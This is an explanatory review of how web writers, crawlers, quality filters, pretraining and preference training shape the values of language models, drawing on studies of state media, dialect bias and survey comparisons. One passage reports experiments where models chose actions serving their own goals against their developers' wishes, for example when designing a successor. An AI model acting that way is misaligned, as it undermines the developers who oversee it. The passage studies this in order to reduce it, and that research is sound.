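Filtering is one of five steps at which some people's views can gain or lose ground before a model answers a question. The evidence is much better for some steps than for others:

| Step | How it could skew values | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes online | Writers differ from the public | Good on who writes, poor on what they value |
| What crawlers collect | Some institutions publish far more than their critics | Good for Chinese state media, patchy elsewhere |
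| What filters keep | Filters may favour text with certain views | Good on topics and sources, almost none on values |
| What the base model learns | The model may repeat the views in its data | Good, but from experiments that add or remove chosen subjects |
| What later training changes | Developers choose example answers and preferred answers | Good, mostly from small open models |

The figures on Reddit users and on pages hosted in India and Nigeria show that people who write on the web aren't representative of the world's population, but they don't show how those writers' opinions differ from other people's. The amount of text expressing a view also doesn't measure how many people hold it, because one person may write thousands of posts and most people write none.

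In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl, with about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or had distributed through an official app. About 3.1 million documents in the corpus, or 1.64%, shared long passages with those articles, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a filter that blocked official web addresses would miss most of them.

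State media make up a much larger share of the web in some smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, reports a share of up to 17.8% of web data for Uyghur. Official news is usually fluent, formal and correctly spelt, so quality filters probably keep a larger share of it than of citizens' complaints on forums, though nobody appears to have measured this.

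Filters aimed at offensive text can also flag text on contested subjects. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* examined sentences flagged by at least one of four harm filters. C4's list of banned words had flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people, 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people, and 99.3% of those that mentioned Central Americans. Because the sample contains only flagged sentences, these percentages don't measure how often filters remove mentions of each group overall. They also don't measure which opinions a corpus loses, since a flagged sentence about transgender people may be friendly or hostile.

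### Do models repeat the views in their data?

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled English documents from six corpora and used language models to classify their politics. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones everywhere:

| Corpus | Use | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
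| Dolma 3 | Pretraining Olmo 3 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last stage of Olmo 3's pretraining | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Later training of Olmo 3 | 6.28 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | Later training of Olmo 3 | 4.46 |

Most text had no clear political leaning. On average, 5.4% of the documents in the pretraining corpora and about 2.5% of the documents used for later training leaned left or right.

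The researchers then measured support for eight kinds of policy, such as expanded social welfare and restrictions on migration. All six corpora leaned the same way on each issue, and the four pretraining corpora had similar profiles, with an average correlation of 0.96. Ceron and colleagues conclude that curation has only a limited effect on a corpus's overall politics. Dolmino 3 is more heavily filtered than Dolma 3 but has almost the same ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text.

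This is the best evidence so far that quality filters leave the broad political balance of English text roughly unchanged, but the corpora also differ in their sources and dates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. The Pile and RefinedWeb, which the researchers describe as the least curated, differed significantly from both Olmo corpora in the strength of their leanings on foreign and economic policy. A left-right scale may also miss the views that matter most to people outside the West.

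Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from European voting advice websites to compare models with their training data. The models' positions on the eight issues had an average correlation of 0.88 with those in their training data. Olmo 3's base model, before any later training, already had a correlation of 0.92 with Dolma 3.

Each of these correlations rests on eight data points. Since the corpora are so alike, a model's answers would probably correlate almost as well with a corpus it had never seen. The figures show that models share the general leanings of the English web but, as the researchers acknowledge, not that changing the corpus would change the model. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found that models' leanings on 32 US Supreme Court cases strongly reflected their training data but had no strong correlation with public opinion in surveys.

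Waight and colleagues tested this by taking a version of Meta's Llama 2 that had been trained on little Chinese text and continuing its pretraining on one of three Chinese collections: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random web pages. They then gave each version standard question-answering training in English. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two collections had a weaker effect in the same direction. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the model trained on scripted news answered that it is not.

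The researchers matched the two news collections by subject, so subject can't explain the difference between them. This is strong evidence that the slant of pretraining text can affect a model's opinions even after later training. But the researchers added concentrated text at the end of pretraining, whereas a filter removes scattered pages throughout.

The closest experiment to a test of filtering concerns opinions about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens, mostly from the DCLM corpus. For one model, they used a word list to remove most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, and repeated remaining text to fill the gap.

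The models then chose between two actions in scenarios such as designing a successor. One action served the AI's own goals against its developers' wishes. The base model trained on unfiltered text chose this harmful option 45% of the time, and the one trained on filtered text chose it 31% of the time. On a second set of questions, the rates were 40% and 22%.

Adding text had a larger effect than removing it. When synthetic stories and articles about well-behaved AI made up about 1% of the training data, the rate of harmful choices fell from 45% to 9%. After identical later training, and with an instruction to be helpful and harmless, this model still chose the harmful option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Documents about badly behaved AI raised the base model's rate to 51%, but after later training that model did better than the unfiltered one, so a base model's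 answers only imperfectly predict those of the finished model.

This filter removed text about the same subject the test covered. A quality filter doesn't target a subject, so its effect on any particular opinion is likely to be smaller and harder to predict.

### The missing experiment

A direct test of quality filters would work like this:

1. Take one large crawl and remove copies and pages without prose.
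2. Make several corpora of the same size from it. One would be a random selection. The others would use different filters, such as Wikipedia perplexity, GPT-3's reference corpus, DCLM's classifier and FineWeb-Edu's ratings.
3. Train the same model on each corpus, at least twice with different random starting points.
4. Give every model identical later training.
5. Put the same value questions to all the models before and after the later training, in many wordings.

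If models trained with different filters disagree more than models trained twice with the same filter, the filter affects values. If the disagreement disappears after step 4, later training has overridden the filter's effect. Testing the same models on dialects and local knowledge would also show whether the three kinds of representation increase and decrease together.

The computing time required may explain why nobody has done this. Each model in the experiment by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, so training two models on each of five corpora would take about 200,000 hours. A first step that needs less computing would be to survey the models that Penedo and colleagues trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu. These models differ only in their training data, but they are small, and base models often give inconsistent answers to survey questions.

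The researchers would also need to choose their scoring method in advance. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes models that differed only in the last stretch of their pretraining data. Their ranking on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, depended on whether the score came from the probabilities of the possible answers or from the text the models wrote. The difference in data had no consistent effect on values.

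### Whose opinions do models match?

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) summarises two 2023 studies that established the usual method of comparing models with public opinion. Santurkar and colleagues compared models' political opinions with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States. Durmus and colleagues used 2,556 questions from international surveys and found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude was closer to Western opinion.

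The international study compares the probability that a model gives to each answer with the share of a country's people who chose it. If $p$ is the model's distribution, $q$ the country's and $m$ the average of the two, the similarity is

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \left( p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i} \right)$$

A score of 1 means identical distributions and 0 means no overlap. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 90%, its similarity is 0.91 to a country where 60% of people say yes and 0.79 to one where 40% do. The score falls slowly as opinions diverge, so a change of a few hundredths can matter. One weakness of the score is that a model that spreads its probability evenly over the answers will score as most similar to whichever country is most divided, even if the model has no leaning.

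*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study that used a different set of international surveys to examine five OpenAI GPT models. All five reflected values close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and far from the more traditional values common in much of the Global South.

Some other models do not fit this pattern. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' moral judgements with two international surveys, country by country. A mid-sized version of Google's Gemma matched local opinion well in many countries. Some large versions of Llama had correlations with the survey results near or below zero, so larger models do not necessarily match local opinion better.

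The language of a question also matters. On a companion website, Waight and colleagues report that nine people compared commercial models' Chinese and English answers to the same political questions about China, without knowing which was which. They rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. The team also examined 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their main language. Models' answers in those languages tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free. This result is only a correlation, but it fits the team's pretraining experiment.

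Models from 2026 seem able to describe much of what people in different countries value. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tests four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on ten World Values Survey questions for 40 countries. The models were better at describing countries' recent values than at tracing how those values had changed. This mainly tests knowledge. A model could describe Egyptian opinion perfectly and still give American answers when the prompt doesn't mention a country.

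*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests whether naming a country in the prompt moves a model's own answers closer to those of people who live there. It covers 101 survey questions, four models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and several styles of prompt. Three of its 13 groups are English-speaking respondents in Britain, Kenya and the United States. Comparing groups that share a language can separate the influence of country from that of language.

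### How much do the answers depend on the wording?

The main objection to all these studies is that a model may change its answer when the question changes slightly, which would be odd if it had settled values. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that researchers disagree about how stable models' preferences are. The papers they cite include *Randomness, Not Representation*.

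Ceron and colleagues dealt with this by putting each statement to the models in 72 ways, combining six versions, including a negated one and one with the opposite meaning, with 12 sets of instructions. They collected 30 answers to each. A model that agreed with every version would therefore not appear to hold a strong opinion. The base models gave weaker and less consistent answers than the finished ones, which makes it harder to tell what pretraining alone has done.

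Repeating questions reduces accidents of wording, but a model's multiple-choice answers may still not predict how it advises someone about a marriage or a strike. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) also acknowledges concerns about how current and representative the answers are in the latest wave of the World Values Survey (259 questions, 2017 to 2021). The differences between countries in these studies are reasonable evidence of a general leaning, but a gap of one or two points on a single survey is not.

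### Preference training as a second selection

Developers turn a base model into a chatbot in two main stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on example answers. Preference training then adjusts it towards answers that people or other models rate highly, often with the help of a reward model, which learns to predict those ratings. At both stages, somebody chooses whose answers and ratings to use.

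Ryan and colleagues compared open models from 2023 before and after this training. They used 245 of the international survey questions, all of which researchers had asked in the same seven countries. The table shows how much closer Llama 2 was to American opinion than to opinion in three other countries, in hundredths on the similarity scale:

| Country | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
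| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The base model was closer to Nigerian opinion than to American, while the chat model was closer to American opinion. The other models showed similar trends. For Germany and Australia, the gap with the United States did not change significantly.

The team also tested dialects with transcripts of a guessing game, in which one player describes a secret word and the model has to name it. After fine-tuning, the accuracy of one model, built on Mistral, rose by 36.3 percentage points on American conversations, 27.9 on Nigerian ones and 20.3 on Indian ones. The gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. However, the base models had been right only about 5% to 8% of the time, too rarely for a large gap to show, so the training may have exposed a difference from pretraining as well as creating a new one.

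Reward models can also treat dialects differently. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used software to convert the prompts and answers into African American English. All 17 models picked the better answer less often after the conversion. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

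The claim that reward models give African American English lower scores is less certain. All 17 models did so when software had converted the texts into the dialect. But when the researchers used 2,365 texts that people had written in the dialect, each paired with a human translation into mainstream English, six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher and nine scored the dialect version higher. Speakers had judged some of the software's conversions only moderately natural, so the lower scores in the first test may be due to awkward wording. The second test isn't conclusive either, because the texts were mostly tweets and were scored without a prompt, which is not how reward models are normally used.

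The way a message is written can affect how a model treats its writer, even when no opinion is involved. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) trained simple classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether it associates a message with a warm or a competent author. These impressions predicted the quality of the model's replies and how much they hedged. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 to write a message from a caring but unintelligent user, it produced a heavily misspelled request for computer help. An English learner who makes similar spelling mistakes could leave the same impression.

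The people who supply the ratings are rarely typical of a model's users. Ryan and colleagues note that OpenAI's early raters were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia, and that most later datasets don't report who the raters were. GPT-4 supplied the ratings for three of the four chatbots they studied.

PRISM, one of the best-known attempts to widen the sample, drew on people in 75 countries. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) took its test questions from PRISM's 8,100 prompts. A dataset can cover many countries and still include only a few people from most of them. Recruiting more widely also achieves little if the answers raters choose between all express the same view.

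### Can later training restore missing views?

Experiments by Bhatia and colleagues suggest that training after pretraining can easily change a model's stance on a familiar issue. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on two popular sets of example answers and tracked their replies to 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. One set, WildChat, contains real conversations with ChatGPT, and 72% of its relevant answers were neutral. A small Llama model trained on it became 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer about immigration, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a machine-written set with mostly supportive answers, moved 15 points towards support for immigration.

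Preference training then changed little. In the two standard datasets the researchers used, the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions and differed mainly in style. When the researchers made pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, one common training method shifted the model's stance strongly, though only part of the way if the model didn't already lean in that direction. Another method had almost no effect because it penalises large departures from the starting model.

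A base model can also influence the reward model that scores its answers, because developers usually build reward models from existing language models. Christian and colleagues compared ten such reward models using a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever in one word. Those built on Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma favoured words about love and relationships. The base models showed the same difference.

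The researchers then trained new reward models on identical preference data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed and then stopped closing. About 100,000 comparisons removed most of the difference between Llama and Gemma, but a gap with Qwen remained. Pretraining therefore has effects that ordinary amounts of preference data may not remove. The study can't show whether filters caused these effects, because the companies' models differ in much more than their filters.

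Values that a developer adds late in pretraining sometimes survive later training. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their added documents by using them only in the last tenth of base training. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), by contrast, training an 8-billion-parameter model to be helpful weakened the compassion for animals it had learned earlier, though training it to code did not.

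When a filter removes a view from the training data, later training can restore the view more easily than the reasons behind it. For example, a filter might remove a local forum where villagers oppose a dam. A few thousand examples in later training might teach the model to say that the dam is a bad idea. But the model probably wouldn't learn which fields the dam would flood, who promised compensation or why the villagers distrust the company, unless somebody wrote that into the examples. The developer also has to know that the view is missing before anyone can restore it.

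### Whom should a model represent?

What counts as a fair corpus depends on whose values a model ought to reflect, and experiments can't settle that.

Some people think that a model should represent everyone who uses it. They would see the drift from Nigerian towards American opinion as a fault, and would want developers to check which groups lose text in filtering, collect more from those groups and recruit raters from many countries. But adding more of a group's text does not necessarily make a model reflect more of its opinions. Adding every available Uyghur page would bring in a lot of state media, presumably much of it Chinese, and might make the model worse at representing Uyghurs. An average of the world's opinions might also satisfy nobody. Ceron and colleagues reject giving all opinions equal room, because that could include defending Nazism. They argue that developers should instead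 document what their corpora contain, so that others can trace where a model's opinions come from.

Others think that a model should follow fixed principles, such as honesty and respect for privacy, whatever the people in the sample believe. On this view, a model should not approve of discrimination just because a majority does. Developers who agree can accept a politically lopsided corpus and rely on later training, or add documents that illustrate good conduct, as Tice and colleagues did. They still need a wide range of English so that the model applies its principles consistently, whatever the user's grammar. Mire and colleagues found a reward model that favoured a refusal when a user asked "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but favoured an answer that gave a PIN when the question omitted "is", as in African American English. The usual objection to fixed principles is that the people who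 write them may mistake the customs of their own country for universal values.

A third position is that each community should be able to steer a model towards its own values. This requires the most from pretraining. In the example of the 1,000 pages, losing every dialect page moved average support by only two points, but it would leave a model with little information about the community's views when a dialect speaker asked for them. A developer who wants a steerable model should therefore keep text from small groups, including opinions that most people dislike and pages that score low for quality.

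Steering also raises the question of who speaks for a community. A model that relies on a national average may leave out people in that country who disagree, and one that relies on official news may repeat the government's account of what people think. A community also may not want a model to copy its speech. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. They recommend letting the speakers decide.
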